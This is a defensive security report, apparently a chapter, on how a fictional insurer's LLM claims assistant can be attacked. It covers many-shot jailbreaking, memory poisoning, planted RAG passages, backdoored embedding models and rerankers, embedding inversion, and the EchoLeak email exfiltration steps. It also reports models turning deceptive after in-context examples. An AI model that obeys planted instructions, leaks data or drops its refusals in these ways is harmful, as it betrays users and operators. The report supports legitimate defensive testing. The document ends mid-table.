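Many applications instead choose examples automatically by searching past cases for those most similar to the new one, much as RAG searches a document store, and adding them to the context. These examples fit the case better, but outsiders have written parts of them. A stored claim, for example, contains the customer's message and perhaps a plumber's report. If the assistant also saves its own replies for reuse, a customer who can manipulate one reply can affect later ones.

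### Many-shot jailbreaking in 2024

The best-known attack that uses examples in the prompt dates from April 2024 and relies on long contexts. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. An attacker could fill the extra room with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then add the question they wanted answered.

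Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but that 256 worked consistently. The improvement followed a power law:

average of −log P = C · n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and n is the number of examples. C reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, α reflects how fast the model picks up the pattern, and K reflects a limit that more examples cannot overcome.

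If K is zero and α is 0.5 (a value invented for illustration), every fourfold increase in n halves −log P, which is the same as taking the square root of P. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after four examples would have a probability of 1 in 100 after 16, 1 in 10 after 64 and about 1 in 3 after 256.

Ordinary safety training and training aimed specifically at this attack both raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the illustration, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples. That helps if the context is short, but contexts had just grown about 250-fold. Performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that a developer could not easily remove the weakness without also making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

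Adding warning text before and after the prompt worked better, cutting the success rate of an attack that used 205 harmful examples from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals at the front of the prompt cut it only to 54%.

### What newer models do

In tests published in 2026, plain harmful examples worked much less well on the stronger models than on two small open-weight ones.

| Model | Harmful examples | Success rate | Source |
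|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 63.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 39.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 10.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 | 10.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | A few | 0% | Polyakov and Kuznetsov |

The two papers used different requests, so their rates are not directly comparable. The example counts are also rough, because Chen and colleagues give the same Llama figure for 32 examples in one place and 64 in another.

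The zero for GPT-5.4 comes from prompts with only a handful of examples, so it may not hold for prompts with hundreds. The model resisted harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form, but when Polyakov and Kuznetsov recast the task in a more abstract format, 24% of requests from a standard harmful set succeeded. In a separate survey, six of the ten OpenAI models they tested resisted every attempt. The six included GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade will be at least as resistant.

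A model that resists many-shot attacks, which use long runs of examples, can still be vulnerable to other attacks that use the context. On one test set, many-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o about 10% of the time, while attacks that escalated gradually over a conversation succeeded every time. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding long stretches of harmless text raised attack success on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models.

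### Poisoned past cases

A jailbreak needs a hostile user. Poisoned examples are a bigger worry for the insurer because the victim is a later, honest customer.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant such examples. The agents, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, saved past cases in a store that all users shared, and added the three to five most similar ones to each new request. The attacker could only send requests and read the replies. In one medical test, the attacker tried to make the agent fetch a different patient's records whenever anyone asked about a particular patient. Across the medical, shopping and question-answering agents, 98.2% of the attacker's requests left a malicious record in the store, and the agents mishandled 76.8% of later requests about the target.

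Additional genuine records sometimes made the poisoning less effective. When the number of other users' requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient-record test, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping test.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, help explain the difference. They repeated the medical attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory store started empty. The rate fell to 6.67% when the store already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. Dong and colleagues' extra requests, by contrast, never mentioned the target, so correct records about the same person or thing seem to protect the agent better than a large store does.

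Retrieving more records weakened that protection. The attack succeeded 6% of the time when the agent retrieved three records, 20% with five and 38% with ten, because a longer list was more likely to include the poisoned ones. The retest covered only one pair of patients, and its search measured similarity by counting changed characters. A search that compares meanings could rank the poisoned records differently.

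### When examples change more than the task

Examples can also change behaviour they don't demonstrate. In the 2024 study, harmful examples from many categories led Claude 2.0 to give deceptive answers, even though none of the examples involved deception. Examples of discrimination alone did not have that effect.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, produced a similar effect with harmless text. They filled the context with true answers to biographical questions about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler. After 32 facts, its answers to five unrelated questions scored only 20–30 out of 100 for good behaviour, while GPT-4.1 scored 70–80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell less, from about 91 to 74.

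The researchers describe the effect as largely role-play. It did not appear with facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, even with 90 examples, so ordinary claims are unlikely to trigger it. In a second experiment, which is closer to the insurer's problem, the researchers added a marker to the Hitler facts and mixed them with unmarked answers from a normal assistant. The model then adopted the persona almost every time a question carried the marker, and much less often otherwise. The examples in the prompt alone had created something like a backdoor, which no scan of the model's weights would find.

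### What examples can reveal

A user may be able to get the model to repeat the examples in its prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover, and to keep secrets out of them. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes attacks that used normal conversation to extract past users' requests from an agent's stored cases.

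Even a model that never quotes an example can leak information about it. In a membership test, an attacker who already has a record tries to tell from the model's answers whether that record is in the context. *TabPATE* (2026) ran such tests on models that make predictions from tables of data. The strongest attacker, who could see the model's probabilities and add examples to the context, identified 75.4% of the records that were present while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were not.

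The test would be less useful to an attacker checking people at random than those rates suggest. If 20 of 10,000 claims were in the context, it would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. An attacker targeting one person would learn much more. A language model that returns only text also reveals less than these models did, so the figures don't apply directly to the claims assistant.

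Automatic selection makes the attack easier. As *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) points out, a randomly chosen set of examples is unlikely to include the attacker's target record. If the system selects examples by similarity, the attacker can describe a claim much like the target's and probably bring the target's claim into the context.

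Differential privacy adds calculated randomness to limit how much any single record can affect an answer. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether it kept an attacker from distinguishing 40 records that were among the examples from 40 that were not. The attacker's AUROC stayed around or below 0.6, where 0.5 is random guessing. Few insurers would need this protection for claims letters, because they can use invented customers in their examples.

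### Twenty past claims, one from an attacker

Suppose the insurer replaces its four fixed examples with the 20 past claims most similar to each new claim. A fraudster files a small, valid claim and states in it that a repair firm now takes payment into a new account. The assistant accepts the statement, and the software saves the exchange as a good example.

A customer then claims for work by the same firm. If several of the other 19 examples show the firm's real account, the assistant will probably use that account. But if the firm is new to the insurer, the other 19 examples concern different firms, and the fraudster's claim is the only evidence of where to send the money. Neither medical study tested this exact mixture of examples, so the insurer would have to measure how often the attack succeeds itself.

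The insurer can change where its examples come from in three ways:

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains | Possible cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review each claim before reuse | Obvious false statements and hidden instructions | Plausible lies; real customers' data | A smaller pool with fewer unusual claims |
| Staff write synthetic claims | Leaks of real records; text from outsiders | Staff mistakes; real details copied by accident | Examples tidier than real claims |
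| The same examples serve every request | Attackers choosing or adding examples | Flaws in the fixed set, repeated in every answer | A worse fit to rare claims |

Automated review is a poor substitute for review by staff. Sunil and colleagues tested a system that scored each record for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 candidates, which left no examples to learn from. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the specific trick used against their patient-record agent. It caught 131 of 135 malicious requests in that test but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A more general instruction caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate requests in the patient-record test.

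The loss of accuracy from fixed examples is harder to predict. According to the paper on document question answering, random examples may do no better than none, but staff would choose the fixed examples carefully, not at random. The insurer can measure the loss by running the 300 ordinary requests from its test plan with no examples, with fixed synthetic examples, and with reviewed claims picked by similarity. If the model gets 276 requests right with the fixed set and 282 with the similar claims, the difference of two percentage points could easily be chance, and the insurer should keep the fixed set.

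If similarity turns out to matter, the insurer can select examples from a pool of reviewed, synthetic claims, and it should stop the assistant from adding to that pool. An insurer that uses real claims should at least remove personal details and allow only one example per customer, so that fraudsters cannot fill the list with their own claims. Regardless of the examples, the payment tool should take account numbers only from a verified list of suppliers.

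### What to look for in the model

A long context leaves room for hundreds of hostile examples, but this matters less in choosing a model because the insurer can cap the length of customers' messages with any model. A cap does not stop poisoned cases, which caused harm in groups of only three to five. The insurer should choose a context long enough for its work and test the model at that length.

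Resistance to long runs of examples varies widely between models, and small open-weight ones did worst in the tests above. The insurer can improve it by adding an example of a refusal after the user's request. Chen and colleagues added one such example to prompts containing 32 harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the user's request. Wrongful refusals on one set of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Position may also explain why refusals at the front did so little in 2024, while warnings on both sides of the prompt worked. These tests used existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about the added refusal may find a way around it.

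The insurer also needs a model that follows the system prompt when an example contradicts it. The role labels that mark system instructions only partly indicate how a model treats text, so the engineers need to test this directly. They can add an invented past claim in which the assistant released £900 without asking anyone, then submit a similar claim and check whether the model still sends it to a person. They should repeat the test with five such examples and with 20, because a model that follows the rule despite one bad example may break it after seeing many.

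## How retrieval changes the risk

Few-shot examples are only a small part of the claims assistant's input, which also includes passages retrieved from a store of policy wordings, manual pages and claim files. Anyone who can add a page to that store may be able to change the answers other people get. Even without an attacker, the search can mistakenly give one person the contents of another person's file.

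### From document to answer

When the insurer loads its claims manual, software extracts the text and splits it into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This model is separate from the one that writes the answers and is usually much smaller. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a passage about "escape of water" has an embedding close to that of a question about a burst pipe. A database stores each embedding with its passage and file name.

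When the customer asks her question, the embedding model turns that into numbers too. The database then scores every passage by its similarity to the question, often with this formula:

score(Q, T) = f(Q) · f(T)

Here f(Q) and f(T) are the embeddings of the question and the passage, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The software puts the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the context, and the model then writes its answer.

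Each step gives an attacker an opening.

| Step | Attack or failure | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Hidden text | White text in a plumber's report becomes an ordinary passage |
| Embedding | Poisoned embedding model | A downloaded model finds an attacker's page for one chosen question |
| Storing | Planted documents; recovery of text from stolen embeddings | A contractor adds a false page to the claims manual |
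| Searching | Permission failure | A clerk gets an answer from a file she cannot open |
| Adding to the context | Indirect prompt injection | A retrieved email contains instructions for the assistant |
| Answering | Data theft through links, images or tool calls | A reply carries a customer's details to an outside address |

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) reviewed 43 publications and found that the known threats concentrate where documents enter the system. It also found 31 publications about attacks and only nine about defences.

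### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how much text an attacker has to plant to control the answer to one question. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The attack works only if the search retrieves the planted text for that question and the model gives the false answer after reading it.

An attacker's text must rank high enough for the search to find it and must also state the false answer convincingly. A copy of the question scores very high in the search but contains no false answer, while a convincing false article may rank too low to be found. The researchers therefore joined two pieces of text. One was a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact. The other raised the search score, and for an attacker who knew nothing about the embedding model, the question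 itself was enough.

They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in each of three large stores. The system retrieved five passages per question.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the store | Attack success rate with PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time with seven other models, including GPT-4. On Natural Questions, planting only copies of the question worked 3% of the time. Planting the false passages without the question worked only 69% of the time, because the search missed about half of them.

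A large document store gives little protection, because a planted text only has to score higher than the few passages closest to the question it targets. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time on the Natural Questions dataset when the store held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The attacker in these tests knew the target question and could add text to the store, but could not read the store or query the model. The attack still usually worked when the researchers rephrased the questions, although its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%.

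The number of passages retrieved mattered much more. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the passages the model read came from the attacker, and few models would do well under those conditions. When the system retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, the attack's success rate fell to 41%, which is still high when only about a tenth of the passages were false. Agents that could search several times before answering gave the false answer 52–72% of the time.

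The planted texts turned up in the search results for only 3 of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so an insurer that tests its assistant on ordinary questions would probably not notice them.

The claims assistant would be vulnerable to this attack if it kept customers' attachments in the same store as the manual. A customer could then upload five documents about the insurer's flood cover, and the assistant might quote them to someone else.

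### Defences and the attacks that followed

Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack that plants one text per question. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also used a single document, and its attack works on questions that require several linked facts.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. Methods that tried to detect planted texts made almost no difference to most attacks, and combinations of methods helped only partly. Adding many more correct texts to the store worked better. On Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11% and that of the strongest single-text attack from 88% to 50%.

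The insurer can only partly replicate this. Wikipedia may state a fact in dozens of places, but the excess on one home policy may appear in a single clause. Repeating the clause across the store would make it harder to outvote, but staff would have to update every copy whenever the excess changed.

Some attacks aim to stop the assistant from answering. In the same benchmark, planted texts made the system refuse 85% of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The refusal rate fell to 3% after the researchers added the correct texts.

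Filters that look for odd language do poorly because the planted passages are fluent. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, instead tried detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. The detectors were set to flag about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted text. They caught none of the 96 that used five, probably because nearly all the retrieved passages then had similarly high scores. A vendor that tests its detector with only one planted text can therefore report excellent results even if the detector misses attacks that use five.

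Warning the model about unreliable retrieved text reduced the risk in one study and increased it in another. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) told models to check the retrieved passages for false information and to use their knowledge of the world, which cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. Dahal and Xiong gave a small Llama model a simpler warning about unreliable evidence, and the share of HotpotQA answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61%. The studies used different models and different wording, so it is hard to say which difference caused the opposite results.

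Even the favourable result may not carry over to a company's own documents. The test questions were about public facts that a model may have learned in training, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. Models did not learn the insurer's current flood excess in training, so they have nothing to compare a planted figure with.

TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts between the rest, did better. In Dahal and Xiong's version, it cut the number of answers endorsing the false claim from 35 to 11 out of 100 on HotpotQA with one planted text. A cruder measure, which counted every answer that mentioned the claim, showed no improvement, because many of the answers produced with TrustRAG mentioned the claim to question it. Nobody knows yet how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy, because on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the AI judge did not give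 a clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes changing how the model processes retrieved passages, and reports the best results so far against single planted documents. Customers cannot make this change to a closed model, which is one reason to prefer open weights.

The kind of document also matters. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats it as the main security variable and notes that one published filter had limited effect on technical documents. The insurer should test any filter on its own policy wordings, first with one planted text, then with five, and also with passages rewritten to evade the filter.

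### The embedding model is a second model to vet

In DisarmRAG, the attacker plants documents and also alters the embedding model. The altered model gives one chosen question an embedding close to that of a planted instruction, which tells the answering model to rely only on the retrieved passages and not to check them. When someone asks that question, the search returns the instruction along with the false passages. For other questions, the search works almost as before.

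On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-4o mini, even though the system prompt told the model to check its sources. The best earlier attack succeeded 48% of the time. Models that reason before answering were no more resistant, and the attack succeeded 94.75% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. When Dai and colleagues altered one embedding model to target 25 questions at once, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-4o mini.

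Ordinary quality tests would barely show the change. When the attack targeted one question, the largest drop on any search measure for Natural Questions was 1.13 percentage points. The TrustRAG defense at first held the attack's success rate to about 22%, but the rate rose to about 72% after the researchers reworded the planted instruction.

The attack works only if the insurer downloads the altered embedding model and also lets the attacker's documents into its store. The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because developers often want an embedding model for a particular language or a smaller machine, and many of these come from little-known publishers. Dai and colleagues counted 355 fine-tuned versions of one popular embedding model, BGE-M3. A Korean version had more than 85,000 downloads.

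The embedding model therefore needs its own entry in the bill of materials and the same checks on origin and files as the model that writes the answers. The insurer can also take its thousand most common questions and compare the passages that the chosen model finds with those that the original publisher's version finds. This comparison is more likely to succeed than a search for a secret backdoor trigger, because an attacker who wants victims has to target a question that people ask. It works only if the attacker's page is already in the store, so engineers should repeat it after large additions.

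Some systems use a third model, called a reranker, to put the retrieved passages in a better order, and a company has to vet this model too. A trustworthy reranker might move the attacker's instruction down the list, but Dai and colleagues altered one so that its relevance score for the planted instruction rose from 0.000 to 0.999 on average across 50 questions.

### Recovering text from embeddings

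The numbers in an embedding look meaningless but can reveal the original text, so teams that treat embeddings as anonymous data are mistaken. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes software that guesses the text, runs the guess through the same embedding model, compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess. After many rounds, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

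Thirty-two tokens is only a sentence or two, and the method reproduced longer passages much less exactly. But a claim file contains many short passages worth stealing, and even a partial reconstruction may include a name and a diagnosis. The attacker also needs access to the embedding model, which is easy to get if the model is public.

Many databases store the original passage beside its embedding, so a thief who copies the whole database doesn't need to reconstruct the text. Reconstruction matters more when a company keeps its documents on its own systems and sends only the embeddings to an outside host. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on search queries, in which an eavesdropper intercepts their embeddings and reconstructs personal data from them.

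The insurer should give embeddings the same protection as the text they came from by encrypting them, restricting who can read them, and deleting them when it deletes the document. If an outside service computes the embeddings, it receives the full text of every document, so its retention terms matter as much as the model provider's.

### Permissions have to apply to the search

The software that builds the index has to read every document it embeds, so companies often give it an account with very broad rights. If the search uses the same account, it can retrieve documents that the user isn't allowed to open. For example, a clerk asks what the company is planning for its Leeds office, the search finds a redundancy plan that only directors may open, and the assistant summarises it for her. She hasn't attacked the system and may not realise that the answer came from a restricted file.

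Telling the model to reveal directors' files only to directors doesn't fix this, because the redundancy plan is already in the model's context and only the model's tendency to follow instructions keeps it from the clerk. If the model broke the rule once in 500 answers (an invented rate), and staff asked 1,000 questions a day that retrieved passages they weren't allowed to see, about two answers a day would reveal restricted information. A prompt injection can raise that rate. Even a refusal can leak information, since "I can't discuss the redundancy plan" reveals to the clerk that there is one.

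The search has to apply the user's permissions before any text reaches the model, because a jailbreak cannot extract a passage that never enters the context. The application passes the database the user's identity from the login system, never from the conversation, and the database searches only the passages that this user may open.

The order of searching and filtering also affects answer quality. If the software picks the five best passages from the whole store and then removes four because they are restricted, the model has to answer from a single passage. Filtering first gives it the five best passages that the clerk is allowed to read.

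Several details tend to go wrong:

- **Stale permissions.** An index that copies permissions every night lets an employee who changes jobs in the morning keep her old access until the evening. Checking the chosen five passages against the live system costs little.
- **Leftover passages.** One manual may become a hundred passages, and deleting the file has to delete all of them.
- **Saved answers.** An answer that the system stored for a director must not go to a clerk who asks the same question.
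- **Loose permissions at the source.** If a salary spreadsheet has been open to all staff by mistake for years, the search makes it easy to find.

The claims assistant is safest when each search is limited to the general policy documents and the logged-in customer's files. The insurer can test this limit by placing invented files with unusual phrases in restricted folders and asking about them from ordinary accounts. The testers should inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answers, since a search may return a restricted passage that doesn't appear in the answer.

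### EchoLeak

Even when permissions are set correctly, an attacker may be able to steal data by exploiting a user's own access. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and documents they are allowed to see. In 2025 the security team Aim Labs disclosed that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. The team named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

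The attack worked in four stages:

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader.
2. Some time later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and the search retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive information from its context into a web address in its reply.
4. The employee's browser loaded that address automatically, as it would for a picture, and so delivered the information to the attacker.

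The employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its system for removing outside links. The final request went through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allowed.

Copilot had opened only files that the employee could open. The failure was that a stranger's text could direct what Copilot did with her private data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. David C's rule would have the same effect, because it would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

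Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. It knew of no attack on a customer and rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, although *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. For about four months in between, customers were exposed to a flaw they could not have known about.

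The general method was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. The attack it describes also used an email to make Copilot collect private data and hide it in a link, but the employee had to click the link. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

A related attack called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the tool find private data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025.

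According to Willison (2025), a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The claims assistant cannot do its job without customers' files or outsiders' documents, so the insurer has to control how the assistant sends data out.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

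Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody has planted malicious documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze of Bloomberg put more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, with and without retrieved documents. Eight of the 11 gave more unsafe answers with retrieval, a result Nouyep and colleagues also report. This happened even when the retrieved documents were safe. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and to 9.2% with it.

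A harmless document can still help with a harmful request. The insurer's manual may explain how investigators recognise a staged car accident, which is ordinary training material for staff but also useful to a fraudster. The extra text may also increase the risk regardless of its content. Shah and colleagues' finding that long stretches of harmless text made several models easier to jailbreak is consistent with this, but they ran a different experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

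The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates probably do not apply to models on sale now. The insurer can measure the effect of retrieval on its shortlisted models by running its harmful test requests twice, once with search on and the usual number of passages in the context, and once with search off.

### What a better model can fix

A buyer can look for a model that follows the developer's instructions when a retrieved passage contradicts them. Published prompt injection tests help compare models on this. They are less useful for judging how a model handles false facts, because a page that gives the wrong flood excess contains no instruction to resist.

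A model's size is a poor guide to how often planted texts will mislead it. With one planted text, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 replies from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in 57 of 100 from one with 70 billion. With five planted texts, the counts were 96 and 95.

The insurer can run its own comparison of the shortlisted models on a copy of its document store. Engineers choose 20 common questions and plant one false passage for each, then repeat the test with five per question. For each model, they count how often it gives the right answer, gives the false one, or points out that the passages conflict. Pointing out the conflict is a good result for a claims assistant, because a person can then look up the clause.

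| Problem | What a better model can do | What the system's design has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved page contains instructions | Follow them less often | Withhold risky tools while outside text is in the context |
| A retrieved page contains a false fact | Notice when passages disagree | Control who can add pages; take key figures from the policy database |
| The search finds a restricted file | Nothing reliable | Filter by the user's permissions before the model reads anything |
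| A reply hides data in a web address | Obey the hidden instruction less often | Remove outside links and images; block unexpected outgoing requests |

The insurer should keep reviewed documents and outsiders' documents in separate stores. When someone asks what the policy covers, the assistant should search only the reviewed store, so that it can't base its answer on a customer's upload. The assistant still has to read the plumber's report for the claim it belongs to, but the software can make the report available only for that claim.

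A list of approved web addresses is a sensible start to stopping data from leaving, but EchoLeak got through using an approved service that passed requests on to other sites. The insurer's list should leave out any address that can forward a request or store a message for others to read. The assistant rarely needs to write a web address, because it can give a policy document's reference number and ordinary software can turn that number into a link to the insurer's own site.

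## How fine-tuning changes the risk

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the insurer cannot undo a bad training record by deleting it, the way it can with a bad example or a false page. If the insurer trains its claims assistant on ten thousand old letters, the assistant may write better letters, but it may also refuse fewer harmful requests than the model the insurer tested and may reveal parts of those letters to strangers.

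### What the training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, each record pairs an input *u*, such as the system prompt and a customer's message, with the desired reply *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log P(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning makes the model as likely as possible to produce the recorded replies. The formula has no term for refusing harmful requests, so training can make any change that improves the letters, including one that damages refusals.

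Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share, but even a small one can remove most of a model's refusals, as the tests below show.

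### The 2023 warning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models of that period and then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
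|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful questions with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 harmless examples that teach absolute obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service.

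The last two rows matter most to a well-meaning company because fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made the models less safe, even though nobody designed either dataset to do harm. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, so careless settings can make a model somewhat less safe even when the data are good.

### Why harmless records can weaken refusals

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that a little further training can disturb it. Fine-tuning may also return the model towards what it learned in pretraining, which involved far more data than safety training.

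*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what each record trains the model to do. Suppose a claims handler once asked how arsonists disguise the source of a fire, and an investigator gave a sensible reply. The record is legitimate, but the original model might refuse the question. Training on the record teaches the model to answer it, and the model may then also answer requests it should still refuse.

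To test this, the researchers added alarming words to harmless requests and kept the harmless answers. With four such words scattered through each request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused 91% of them. After training on these requests and answers, it answered 69% of a separate set of harmful requests without any refusal phrase. When the same four words came together at the end of each request, the model at first refused 94%, and after training it answered only 5% of the harmful set. It had apparently learned to ignore words in that position, so its general tendency to refuse remained intact.

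In another experiment, researchers rewrote 100 harmless requests in four increasingly suspicious ways. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions, respectively. They then trained the model on each version separately and measured its average harm score on a standard test, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. The scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, while training on the unmodified requests left the score at 1.00. Each score comes from one training run, so their order is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

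A content filter would not catch such data. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the rewritten examples in the main dataset. The insurer can run a more useful check by sending its training inputs to the original model and counting the refusals. If the model refuses many of them, the dataset needs attention even though no record contains harmful content.

### How newer models hold up

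Fine-tuning on ordinary data did much less damage in recent tests than in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained two small Llama models and a Qwen model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the harm scores on the same test stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. After Li and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 95% of harmful requests, up from 82%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 99%, down from 100%.

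The settings still matter, however. Li and colleagues also trained the same two models repeatedly on ten harmless questions, such as how to build a birdhouse, first with one set of answers and then with another. The refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% for the Llama model and from 100% to 22% for the Qwen model. This was a deliberate attack, and an insurer with ten thousand letters would not train this way. But a team that trains many times on a tiny dataset to correct one persistent behavior would be using a worryingly similar method.

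Unlike researchers, who choose their own training recipes, a buyer may download a model that someone else fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 20 public derivatives with the instruction-trained models they came from. It converted the results of 15 test sets to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and averaged them within each of four areas.

| Parent model (derivatives) | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
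|---|---|---|---|---|
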